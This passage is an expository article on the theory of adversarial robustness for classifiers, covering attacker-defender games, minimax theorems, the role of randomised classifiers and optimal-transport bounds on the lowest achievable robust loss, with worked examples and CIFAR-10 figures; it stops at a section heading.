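# Attacker–classifier games and the lowest achievable robust loss: exact bounds, relaxations and their cost

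## The game between attacker and classifier, and what it bounds

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. In a test-time attack, or evasion attack, someone alters an input after training has ended so that the classifier mislabels it. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes changes to images that are too small for a person to see. It also describes physical attacks, such as black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

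Vassilev and colleagues trace known examples back to 1988, but research took off after 2013, when two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation, the family of methods used to train neural networks, can also search for an alteration that fools one. Since then, teams have repeatedly published defences tested against fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

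Such a record shows which side is ahead, but not how good a defence could be. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) studied the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on a two-label problem, given the data and what the attacker may do. This minimum does not depend on any particular network or training method, so all of them can be compared against it.

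### Budget, neighbourhood and robust loss

Each input x has a true label y. The neighbourhood N(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may produce from x. It is usually a ball, N(x) = {x̃ : d(x, x̃) ≤ ε}, where d is a distance and ε is the attacker's budget. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance computed over all pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. When ε = 0, the neighbourhood contains only x and the problem becomes ordinary classification.

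All of this assumes that the alteration does not change the true label, so a slightly altered picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird. This assumption is plausible for small ε but less plausible for large ε, where the attacker could in principle turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a plane.

A hard classifier gives each input one label, while a soft classifier h assigns a probability h(x̃)_y to each label y at the point x̃. A soft classifier can be seen as drawing its label at random with those probabilities, against an attacker who knows them but must choose x̃ before the draw. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, use the loss ℓ(h(x̃), y) = 1 − h(x̃)_y, which is the probability of a wrong label and is always 0 or 1 for a hard classifier.

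The robust loss of h is its average loss when every input gives way to the worst point in its neighbourhood:

L(h) = E[ sup over x̃ in N(x) of ℓ(h(x̃), y) ].

Here E is the average over labelled examples (x, y), and "sup" is the largest loss, or the value the losses approach if there is no largest. Counting successes is often easier. Let q, the robustly correct probability of an example, be the lowest probability that h gives the true label anywhere in the neighbourhood. Then L(h) = 1 − E[q]. If a classifier gives the true label probability 0.9 at x, but as little as 0.2 at a point the attacker can reach, then q = 0.2 and the loss on that example is 0.8.

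The optimal robust loss L* is the lowest value of L(h) over all classifiers h (strictly the infimum, in case no classifier attains it). A classifier here is any rule that maps inputs to label probabilities, even one that no neural network could represent or that no one could find by training.

### Who plays, and for what

The definition of L* describes a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a classifier h, and the attacker picks a point in each example's neighbourhood, possibly at random. The payoff is the expected loss, which the attacker tries to maximise and the defender tries to minimise, so the game is zero-sum.

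The value of the game can depend on who moves first. If the defender commits to a classifier h and the attacker replies with full knowledge of it, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee is the minimum over h of the maximum over attacks. This is called the upper value, and it equals L*. If the attacker instead commits first to a plan, a possibly randomised rule for where to move each example, the defender replies with the best classifier for the altered data. The maximum over plans of the resulting minimum loss is the lower value. It cannot exceed the upper value, because a player never does worse by moving second and seeing the other's choice. Proving that the two values are equal requires further conditions.

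*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. Half the weight sits at 0 with label −1, and a quarter sits at each of −1 and 1 with label +1. The defender has two hard classifiers: f₁ answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each errs on a quarter of the weight without an attacker and on all of it with one. If the defender tosses a fair coin between f₁ and f₂, the loss under attack drops to 3/4. The attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers answer −1, but has to send the point at 0 left or right and so fools the classifier there only half the time. An attacker who commits first can also randomise, sending the point at 0 left or right with equal chance, and the defender's loss is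 then 3/4 with either classifier. If the defender commits first, however, the attacker gains nothing by randomising.

When both players randomize, the value of this game is 3/4. This exceeds L* for these data because the defender can choose only between f₁ and f₂. A classifier that always answers −1 errs only on the two outer points, so its robust loss is 1/2, lower than that of any mixture of f₁ and f₂.

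L* bounds the robust loss of every architecture from below, because the minimum over a subset of classifiers can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, state this inequality for any family of classifiers, including neural networks and kernel machines. Hard classifiers are a subset of soft ones, so their optimum may also be higher than L*. Robust training attempts to solve the restricted game. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts from the same zero-sum problem, with the minimum taken over a network's parameters.

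The game view is older than the work on images. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game that was not zero-sum, because spammer and filter had separate payoffs. They stated that an equilibrium always exists, and is fairly quick to compute, when each alteration is either possible at a unit cost or impossible. They doubted that the equilibrium would be useful in practice, since neither player knows the probability of every possible message.

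A finite dataset removes that last obstacle because it lists every example with its weight, but the answer may not carry over to new inputs.

### Bounds from plans and from classifiers

L* is tractable because a single attacker plan gives a lower bound on the robust loss of every classifier. This avoids searching through all classifiers one by one, which would be impossible.

Fix a plan A. It turns the dataset into a collection of altered inputs, each still carrying its true label. The defender's best reply is to name, at each altered point, whichever label has the most weight there. The loss of that reply is 1 minus the sum of those largest weights; call it v(A). Every classifier loses at least v(A) against this plan, and at least as much again against an attacker who tailors the attack to it. Hence v(A) is a lower bound on L*. From the other side, L* is a minimum over classifiers, so the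 true robust loss of any one of them is an upper bound:

v(A) ≤ L* ≤ L(h), for every feasible plan A and every classifier h.

This holds for any plan and any classifier, though a poor plan gives a weak bound. If a plan A and a classifier h satisfy v(A) = L(h), both are optimal. Bhagoji and colleagues use an argument of this form to find the exact optimum for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

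In the example on the line, the attacker can send half of the weight at 0 to 1/2, where it meets the weight from 1, and the other half to −1/2, where it meets the weight from −1. Each label then has weight 1/4 at each meeting point, so v(A) = 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. The classifier that always predicts −1 also has a loss of 1/2, so L* = 1/2.

A plan is fixed before any classifier exists, so carrying it out requires knowing the data and their labels but not the network, and the bound v(A) still holds. This partly answers Lowd and Meek's objection in *Adversarial Learning* that earlier work unrealistically gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. The objection is fair for the upper value, where the attacker responds to h.

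### Two conflicting examples

The smallest interesting dataset has two examples with different labels, each of weight 1/2, whose neighbourhoods share a point. Such a pair is called a conflict because the attacker can make the two examples identical. For example, if a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 2 on a line, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move both to 1.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the robustly correct probabilities of the cat and the dog. At the shared point the classifier has a total probability of 1 to divide between labels, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. The defender's problem becomes:

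maximise ½q₁ + ½q₂, subject to q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, with q₁ and q₂ each between 0 and 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to inequalities between weighted sums. Its maximum is 1/2, so L* = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Several classifiers achieve this loss, including one that always outputs "cat", one that always outputs "dog", and one that chooses between them by a fair coin toss on every input.

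How does one know that 1/2 is the maximum without trying every pair of numbers? Multiply the inequality q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1 by 1/2. The left side is now exactly the quantity to maximise, and the right side is 1/2. Every linear program has a second program, its dual, that searches for such multipliers systematically. Give the multiplier z₁₂ to the shared inequality, and z₁ and z₂ to the plain limits q₁ ≤ 1 and q₂ ≤ 1. Adding up the multiplied inequalities gives

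(z₁₂ + z₁)q₁ + (z₁₂ + z₂)q₂ ≤ z₁₂ + z₁ + z₂.

If both brackets are at least 1/2, the right side is an upper bound on ½q₁ + ½q₂. The dual program gives the lowest such bound. It minimises z₁₂ + z₁ + z₂ subject to z₁₂ + z₁ ≥ 1/2 and z₁₂ + z₂ ≥ 1/2, with no multiplier negative. The minimum is 1/2, reached at z₁₂ = 1/2 and z₁ = z₂ = 0. The two programs have the same optimal value by strong duality, which holds whenever a linear program has a finite optimum.

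Dai and colleagues interpret the dual as the attacker's side of the game. The multiplier z₁₂ is the amount of each example's weight that the attacker moves to the shared point, while z₁ and z₂ are the amounts left in place. Setting z₁₂ = 1/2 means always moving both examples to the point 1. An attacker who never moves them has z₁ = z₂ = 1/2 and z₁₂ = 0, for a total of 1, which gives the trivial bound L* ≥ 0. An attacker who moves them half the time has all three multipliers at 1/4, for a total of 3/4 and the bound L* ≥ 1/4. If the cat has weight 0.7 and the dog 0.3, the defender accepts errors on the dog and L* falls to 0.3.

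Real datasets lead to the same kind of program, but with more inequalities, one for each conflict. With three or more labels, a conflict can involve more than two examples.

### Three questions about a percentage

Papers on robustness report percentages that look alike and are easy to confuse. Some measure how badly a known attack hurts a particular network, some describe what can be proved about that network, and others describe the best that any classifier could achieve on the data. Only the last kind concerns L*.

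Evaluators usually test robustness with attacks because exact verification is so demanding. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that verifying that no point in a neighbourhood changes the predicted label is computationally intractable in general. Evaluators instead search for misclassified points near each input and count the inputs for which they find none. The search may miss some of these points, so the share of surviving inputs is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and the measured loss is a lower bound on L(h). A certificate is a proof that the prediction for one input cannot change within the budget. Counting certified inputs errs in the other direction, because an input without a certificate may still be safe. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes empirical robustness,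 which rests on observed attack outcomes, from certified robustness, which rests on guarantees for individual inputs under the method's assumptions.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from both certificates and attacks for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without an attacker, the network labelled 81.1% of the images correctly. At an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42), certificates guaranteed correct labels for 40.4% of the images, while 62.6% were still labelled correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. The network's true robust loss at this budget is therefore between 0.374 and 0.596. At a third of the budget, the range is much narrower, from 0.239 to 0.301.

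These numbers give only a weak upper bound on L*. The certified figure shows that L(h) is at most 0.596, so L* on the same images is also at most 0.596. The attack figure gives no bound on L*, because 0.374 and L* are both at most L(h) and the measurement doesn't determine which is lower. A stronger attack would raise the attack figure from 0.374 towards L(h) without narrowing the range of possible values for L*.

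The attacked images are a feasible plan, so they give a lower bound, v(A). But v(A) counts only the weight that ends up on points shared between labels. An attack on a network pushes each image across that network's own boundary, which need not make an image of a cat coincide with an image of a dog. If no two altered images with different labels are identical, v(A) = 0.

L* can be far below the loss of the best trained networks. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Dai and colleagues put L* for CIFAR-10 at 0, while the best certified network on a public leaderboard had a loss of 0.6. An L* of 0 means that no two images with different labels are close enough for the attacker to turn them into the same image. It does not show how to build a network that would exploit this spacing.

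Proofs establish when the two values of the game agree and what L* equals. Measurements of running time and tightness show how practical it is to compute L*, or a bound that takes less computation, on real images. Comparisons with trained networks measure how far the networks' robust loss exceeds L*, and statistical results address whether a value computed from a finite sample holds for inputs outside it.

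## What is proved about who moves first

Every attacker plan gives a valid lower bound on L*, whichever player moves first, but the order of play affects how tight the best of these bounds can be. If the lower value of the game were less than the upper value, even the best plan would give a bound below L*. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two values are equal and the best lower bound is L*.

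### A game with one input

Suppose the attacker can turn a single input into either of two altered versions, x₁ and x₂. Classifier F mislabels x₁, classifier G mislabels x₂, and classifier H is right about both. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker plays x₁ | Attacker plays x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 |

Without H, a defender who commits to F or to G loses 1, because the attacker picks the version that this classifier gets wrong. An attacker who commits to x₁ gains nothing, because the defender responds with G. The upper value is 1 and the lower value is 0. If the defender tosses a fair coin between F and G, the expected loss is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. An attacker who moves first can also guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between x₁ and x₂. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the upper and lower values are equal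 in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves when both sides can randomise.

If the defender can also use H, the loss drops to 0 without randomizing. So half of the original loss of 1 came from having to commit to a single classifier, and the other half from not having H. The attacker's coin toss guaranteed a loss of at least 1/2 against F, G and their mixtures, but 1/2 is not a lower bound on L*, which is 0 here.

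### Mixing classifiers from a restricted family

Von Neumann's theorem does not cover the networks of a given architecture, because they form an infinite family. Meunier and colleagues proved that the two values agree for such families too, with any number of labels. In their game, the defender picks a probability distribution over the network's parameters, and the attacker picks any distribution of altered examples that keeps the labels and moves no probability mass farther than ε. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that its value at a limit point is at least as high as any limit of the values leading up to it. The zero-one loss of a network with continuous activations qualifies if a score exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error.

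When both sides randomise, the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution. Any mixture of two permitted attacker plans is also permitted, and any sequence of plans has a subsequence that converges to a permitted plan. The proof uses these properties to apply Fan's minimax theorem, which extends von Neumann's to infinite games. The attacker always has an optimal plan, but the defender may only be able to come within any δ > 0 of the value, without an optimal mixture that reaches it. Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal mixture exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The zero-one loss is generally not lower semicontinuous, because it jumps up to 1 at the boundary. If the list of classifiers is finite, the defender always has an optimal mixture.

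The defender gains nothing by randomizing over classifiers when the attacker's plan is already fixed, so the lower value is the same for single classifiers as for mixtures. Any gap between the two orders of play for single classifiers therefore equals what the defender can gain by randomizing.

Whether mixing two particular classifiers helps depends on how their weaknesses overlap. Let η₁ and η₂ be their robust losses, and let r be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single alteration that fools both. On those examples an even mixture loses 1/2, where each classifier alone loses 1. On all others the mixture's loss is just the average of the two. The even mixture therefore has a robust loss of

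(η₁ + η₂)/2 − r/2,

which is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when r > |η₁ − η₂|. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a mixture of two classifiers to beat both. Uneven weights cannot rescue a pair that fails it, because the loss is piecewise linear in the weight and bends only at 1/2. For robust losses of 0.5 and 0.6 and r = 0.2, the mixture loses 0.45. If r is only 0.05 it loses 0.525, and the defender should simply use the better classifier.

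### Does a good defence need randomness?

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that it matters who moves first. They changed the game slightly by penalizing the attacker for every example moved, or for the average distance moved. They proved that, with either penalty, a game with two labels and no randomness has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of one classifier and one attack in which each is a best reply to the other.

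The reason is easiest to see when the attacker is penalized for each example it moves. It then moves only those close enough to the boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the boundary loses the examples that carry its label, so the few examples of the other label there become the majority, and the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip. The original attack is then no longer a best reply. The argument fails without the penalty. For two bell curves on a line, Pinot and colleagues themselves describe an equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary by the full budget and the defender leaves the boundary where it was.

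They also proved that a mixture can beat any single classifier h₁ in the game with a charge. The defender computes the best attack on h₁, trains a second classifier h₂ as the best reply to that attack, and then uses h₁ most of the time and h₂ occasionally. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, such a mixture labelled 55% of images correctly under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks at about the same budget and gained only a little over one percentage point, and even two networks took about four times as long to train as one. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that existing methods for building randomised ensembles proved more vulnerable than first claimed, so the 13-point gain may be overstated.

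With two labels and no limit on the classifier, the defender never needs randomness in the game without a charge. Let p(x̃) be the probability that any given soft classifier assigns to the label +1 at x̃. Draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, and form the hard classifier that outputs +1 wherever p(x̃) ≥ t. On an example labelled +1, the attacker can fool this hard classifier exactly when t exceeds the lowest value of p in the neighbourhood. This happens with probability 1 minus that lowest value, which is also the soft classifier's robust loss on the example. The same argument works for the label −1, using the highest value of p. The soft classifier's robust loss is therefore the average of the hard classifiers' robust losses, so at least one hard classifier does no worse than the soft one.

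If the true label in the one-input game is +1, the even mixture of F and G gives that label probability 1/2 at both x₁ and x₂. Any threshold below 1/2 produces H, which has a loss of 0, and any threshold above 1/2 produces a classifier that is wrong at both points. The average loss over thresholds is the 1/2 found before. In the earlier example on the line, a threshold above 1/2 turns the mixture of f₁ and f₂ into the better classifier that always answers −1.

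Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that earlier studies disagreed on whether probabilistic classifiers are more robust than deterministic ones. They show that a mixture of deterministic classifiers from a base family can be more robust than every classifier in that family, but that some deterministic classifier from a larger family is at least as robust as the mixture. They describe the larger family explicitly for randomised ensembles and for classifiers that add noise to their inputs or parameters. The result may be of limited practical use, since the deterministic classifier could be harder to represent or train than the mixture.

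Thresholding works only for two labels. With three labels, three examples that conflict in pairs can be enough to give soft classifiers an advantage over all hard ones. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study discrete data with several labels and concluded that randomisation can play a crucial role there.

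### Equilibrium over all two-label classifiers

Thresholding removes the defender's need to randomize, but it does not show that the two orders of play give the same value. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that they do for two labels in ordinary d-dimensional space, with any norm and any balance between the labels. They also proved that each side has an optimal move, so the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. It is pure in the usual sense for the defender, who needs only a single hard classifier. The attacker's single move is an entire altered distribution, which may still split the weight of one example between several places, as in the example on the line.

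Their proof turns on one inequality. A hard classifier amounts to a region S of inputs that it labels +1. Let v(S) be the weight of the examples with a given label that the attacker can move into S. Then for any two regions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T).

This can be checked one example at a time. An example that the attacker can move into the overlap S ∩ T counts twice on each side. An example that the attacker can move into S or T, but not into the overlap, counts once on the left and at least once on the right. In 1973, Huber and Strassen developed a theory of robust statistical tests for functions with this property. Pydi and Jog use that theory to obtain a worst pair of altered distributions, one for each label.

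The inequality also shows that the union and intersection of two optimal classifiers are optimal. If S and T are both optimal, the losses of S ∪ T and S ∩ T add up to at most 2L*, and neither can be below L*, so both equal L*. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) lists this among the known properties of optimal robust classifiers.

In more general spaces, Pydi and Jog assume that any two points have a midpoint, so the attacker can move two examples a distance of 2ε apart to the same point. The two values are still equal, but there may be no optimal classifier, only classifiers within any δ of the optimum. These results don't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because Pydi and Jog's attacker faces no penalty for moving examples. Pydi and Jog left open how far the equilibrium result extends beyond two labels.

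### Is the robust loss well defined?

The robust loss of a region S depends on the probability of its expansion, the set of all inputs from which the attacker can reach S. Probability theory does not assign a probability to every set. It usually starts from the Borel sets, those built from open sets by countable unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog show that for every ε > 0 some Borel region has an expansion that is not Borel, so the region's robust loss is undefined under the usual definition. They report that neglecting such points had led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

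One remedy is to assign probabilities to more sets. In d-dimensional space, the expansion of S contains every point at distance less than ε from S and no point at distance more than ε. Pydi and Jog prove that the points at distance exactly ε have zero volume, so the expansion is measurable in Lebesgue's wider sense. Another remedy is to replace the expansion with the closed set of all points at distance at most ε from S, but this slightly changes the game. If S is the open interval (0, 1), the closed set includes −ε, but an attacker starting there can get only as far as 0, which is outside S.

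Papers also differ in how they describe the attacker. They use the worst point in each neighbourhood, a rule that sends each input to one new point, a randomised rule, or a shift of the whole distribution that moves no weight farther than ε. Pydi and Jog prove that all four give the same robust loss for a fixed classifier when the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. The worst-point and whole-distribution versions still agree under weaker conditions. A result proved for one description therefore usually carries over to the others, although the conditions need checking.

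None of these difficulties arises on a finite dataset, because the attacker either can or cannot move each example into S, and the robust loss is a finite sum.

### Does a best classifier exist?

In ordinary classification, choosing the more probable label at each input gives an optimal classifier. This rule fails under attack because the loss on an example depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the example's neighbourhood. Classifiers' losses might then come arbitrarily close to L* without any classifier reaching it.

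Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that an optimal hard classifier exists for two labels in d-dimensional space when the neighbourhoods are balls in any norm. They assume that the examples of at least one label have a probability density, so that any set of zero volume has zero probability under that label's distribution.

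The proof by Awasthi and colleagues begins with a sequence of regions whose robust losses approach L*. The regions need not converge, just as 1/x² approaches its infimum of 0 only as x grows without bound. But each region's expansion is a union of balls of fixed radius, so it cannot become arbitrarily thin. This lets them choose a subsequence whose expansions converge except on a set of zero volume, which does not affect the loss under the density assumption. Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of integrals, then shows that a limit of the regions has a loss no higher than L*.

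Some optimal region is a union of closed balls of radius ε. Any region labelled +1 can be put in this form by deleting the points that lie in no such ball inside it. An example labelled +1 is safe only if its whole neighbourhood lies in the region, so the deletion harms none of the safe examples. A smaller region can only make it harder for the attacker to push examples labelled −1 into it. The deletion therefore never increases the robust loss, which means that thin spikes and slivers in a decision region never help a robust classifier.

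The extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the original conference paper and adds the density assumption. It leaves existence open for attackers who rotate an input or rescale its coordinates.

On a finite dataset, which has no density, some hard classifier always achieves the lowest robust loss, and no such theorem is needed to show it. A hard classifier's robust loss depends only on which examples it labels correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. With n examples there are at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so there are finitely many losses and one of them is the smallest.

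### Losses used in training

Training usually replaces the zero-one loss with a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimise. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of two-label surrogates, the optimal loss is the same whichever side moves first, and both sides have optimal moves. The proof does not require the data distribution to have a density. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses this theorem to derive the same conclusions for the zero-one loss. Whether minimising a surrogate also minimises the zero-one loss is a separate question.

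Frank and Niles-Weed proved that every optimal attacker plan is a best attack on every optimal classifier. They suggested that this may explain transfer attacks, in which an alteration made to fool one network also fools another. Pinot and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their game, which penalizes the attacker for altering inputs. In that game, a plan designed to work against any classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed's explanation applies most directly to networks close to the optimum, but the best certified network in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison was far from it.

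### Taking turns may never reach the equilibrium

If F and G are the only classifiers in the one-input game and the players take turns replying to each other's last move, play cycles from F to x₁, G, x₂ and back to F. Adversarial training, the most common way to make networks robust, alternates similarly. It attacks the current network, updates the network on the altered examples, and repeats.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analysed this alternation for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and several features that are independent given the label. Feature j has mean μⱼ when the label is +1 and −μⱼ when it is −1, and the attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. Feature j is non-robust if ε ≥ |μⱼ|, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.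 The defender minimises a support vector machine objective, which penalises large weights and examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

Balcan and colleagues prove that when the attacker and classifier take turns, a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. For example, a feature might average μ = 0.1 for the label +1, and the attacker's budget might be 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it down by 0.3 for the label +1 and up by 0.3 for the label −1. The average for the label +1 becomes −0.2, so retraining produces a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shifts, the average becomes 0.4, and the weight turns positive again. With enough weakly informative non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on those features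 and training never converges. On synthetic data, the model trained by alternation labelled every unaltered test example correctly, but its robust accuracy was zero.

At equilibrium, by contrast, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, 0.1 in the example, so that the feature averages 0 for both labels. The defender then gives the feature zero weight, and the attacker has no reason to change the shift because doing so wouldn't affect the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of their game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. For a linear model, one can also substitute a formula for the worst attack into the objective and minimise it directly, which again gives non-robust features zero weight. No such formula is available for deep networks, and in practice adversarial training takes small steps instead of complete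 best replies. The theorem shows that alternation can fail even in a very simple setting, but not how often it fails in networks.

### Existence without a number

An existence theorem does not determine the value of L*, which could be 0.01 or 0.4. Pydi and Jog's equilibrium result does not specify where to draw the boundary on a given dataset, and Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing the optimal attacks as an open problem.

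Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for mixing a finite list of K classifiers. In each round, it finds the best attack on the current mixture and shifts probability towards the classifiers that withstand it. After T rounds, the best mixture so far is within 2δ + 2M√K/√T of the optimum for that list, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in evaluating the attack. With four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 2δ + 0.04. Keeping δ small is difficult because finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

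*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids this by limiting both players to finite lists of known attacks and defences, so that linear programming can solve the game in polynomial time. But limiting the defences can raise the game's value and limiting the attacks can lower it, so the result may be above or below L*. To get a lower bound on L*, one may limit the attacker but must allow the defender every possible classifier.

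## Exact results for two classes

With two classes, the attacker does best by pairing as much of one class with the other as the budget allows, because every classifier loses at least half the weight of a conflicting pair. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the best such pairing gives L* exactly. This replaces the search over all classifiers with an optimal transport problem, in which one distribution is moved onto another at the least total cost.

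### The transport theorem

Let classes A and B have equal total weight, and let P_A and P_B be the distributions of their inputs. A coupling is a way of pairing the two classes completely. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P_A and x′ follows P_B. Each pair carries a charge:

c(x, x′) = 0 if N(x) and N(x′) share a point, and 1 otherwise.

The transport cost C is the lowest average charge of any coupling. The theorem states that

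C = 1 − 2L*, or equivalently L* = (1 − C)/2.

If the attacker can pair all of P_A with P_B using only conflicting examples, then C = 0 and L* = 1/2, which is no better than guessing. If there are no conflicts, then C = 1 and L* = 0. Without an attacker, C is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P_A and P_B assign to the same set, and the formula reduces to the standard one for the lowest classification error.

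Bhagoji and colleagues require each neighbourhood N(x) to be closed and non-empty, and not to expand abruptly when x changes slightly, but they do not require a distance. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, gives pixel erasure as an example of an attack that no distance describes. When there is a distance and every two points have a midpoint, two neighbourhoods of radius ε share a point exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart. This can fail without midpoints. If pixel values must be whole numbers and ε = 1/2, two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel are 2ε apart, but the attacker cannot change either image, so their neighbourhoods share no point.

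### Why the bound is exact

Any attacker plan turns P_A and P_B into two altered distributions, and the defender's best reply loses half of the weight on which they overlap. Pairing the overlapping weight point by point, pairing the rest in any way, and tracing every altered input back to its original gives a coupling of P_A and P_B. The two originals in each pair from the overlap can reach the same point, so the pair's charge is 0. The overlap therefore cannot exceed 1 − C. Conversely, given an optimal coupling, the attacker can send both members of every pair with charge 0 to a point they can both reach. The best plan therefore guarantees a loss of (1 − C)/2.

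Now take any hard classifier h. For x in class A, let a(x) = 1 if h answers A everywhere in N(x), and 0 otherwise. Define b(x′) in the same way for class B. Where two neighbourhoods share a point, h cannot give both answers there, so

a(x) + b(x′) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′).

Averaging the left side over a coupling gives the sum of the robust accuracies on the two classes, which is 2(1 − L(h)). The inequality therefore implies that L(h) is at least (1 − C)/2 for every h.

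The remaining step is to find a classifier that reaches this value. In transport theory, two functions f and g are potentials for the charge if g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for every pair. By Kantorovich duality, the transport version of linear programming duality, the highest possible value of E[g] − E[f] is C. Every classifier gives potentials f = 1 − a and g = b, for which E[g] − E[f] = 1 − 2L(h). But potentials can take any real value, while those from a hard classifier are always 0 or 1, so duality alone does not show that some classifier achieves C.

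Bhagoji and colleagues construct such a classifier from an optimal coupling:

1. Keep every class B example whose pair has a charge of 1.
2. Give up every class A example that conflicts with a kept class B example.
3. Keep the class B partners of the examples just given up, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.
4. Keep the remaining class A examples and give up the remaining class B examples.

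The chain cannot reach a class A example in a pair with a charge of 1, because swapping partners along the chain would then give a coupling with a lower total charge than the optimal one. Every pair with a charge of 0 therefore has exactly one kept member, and every pair with a charge of 1 has two. No two kept examples conflict, so a classifier can be right about all of them by answering B wherever the attacker can move a kept class B example and A everywhere else. This classifier is optimal, and its loss is half the weight of the pairs with a charge of 0, or (1 − C)/2.

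### A shorter proof for distance-based attacks

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, cite this theorem as the closest earlier result and give a shorter proof for attackers limited by a distance. Let S be the region where a classifier answers A. A class A example is safe if it lies in S shrunk by ε, and a class B example is at risk if it lies in S expanded by ε. Hence

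1 − 2L(h) = P_A(S shrunk by ε) − P_B(S expanded by ε).

Strassen's theorem, a classical result on transport with charges of 0 and 1, gives C as the highest value of a similar difference:

C = sup over closed sets T of P_A(T) − P_B(T expanded by 2ε).

The last step is to show that the two expressions have the same highest value. Given S, let T be S shrunk by ε. Then T expanded by 2ε lies within S expanded by ε, so T's value is at least as high as S's. Given T, let S be T expanded by ε. Then S shrunk by ε contains T, and S expanded by ε is T expanded by 2ε, so S's value is at least as high as T's.

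The proof needs only closed regions, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues allow every measurable region. It also implies that L* = 1/2, meaning no classifier can beat random guessing under attack, exactly when one class can be rearranged into the other without moving any mass farther than 2ε. Pydi and Jog also derive the bound L* ≥ ½(1 − W₁/2ε), where W₁ is the ordinary transport distance, the lowest average distance that the mass must travel. They say bounds of this kind are often too loose to use.

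In 2022, Pydi and Jog extended the theorem to classes of unequal weight. If class A has T times the weight of class B, with T ≥ 1, then

L* = (1 − C′)/(T + 1),

where C′ is the lowest average charge for pairing all of B with an equally heavy part of A. With a single cat of weight 0.7 and a single dog of weight 0.3 that conflict, C′ = 0 and T + 1 = 1/0.3, so L* = 0.3, as before.

### Six points on a line

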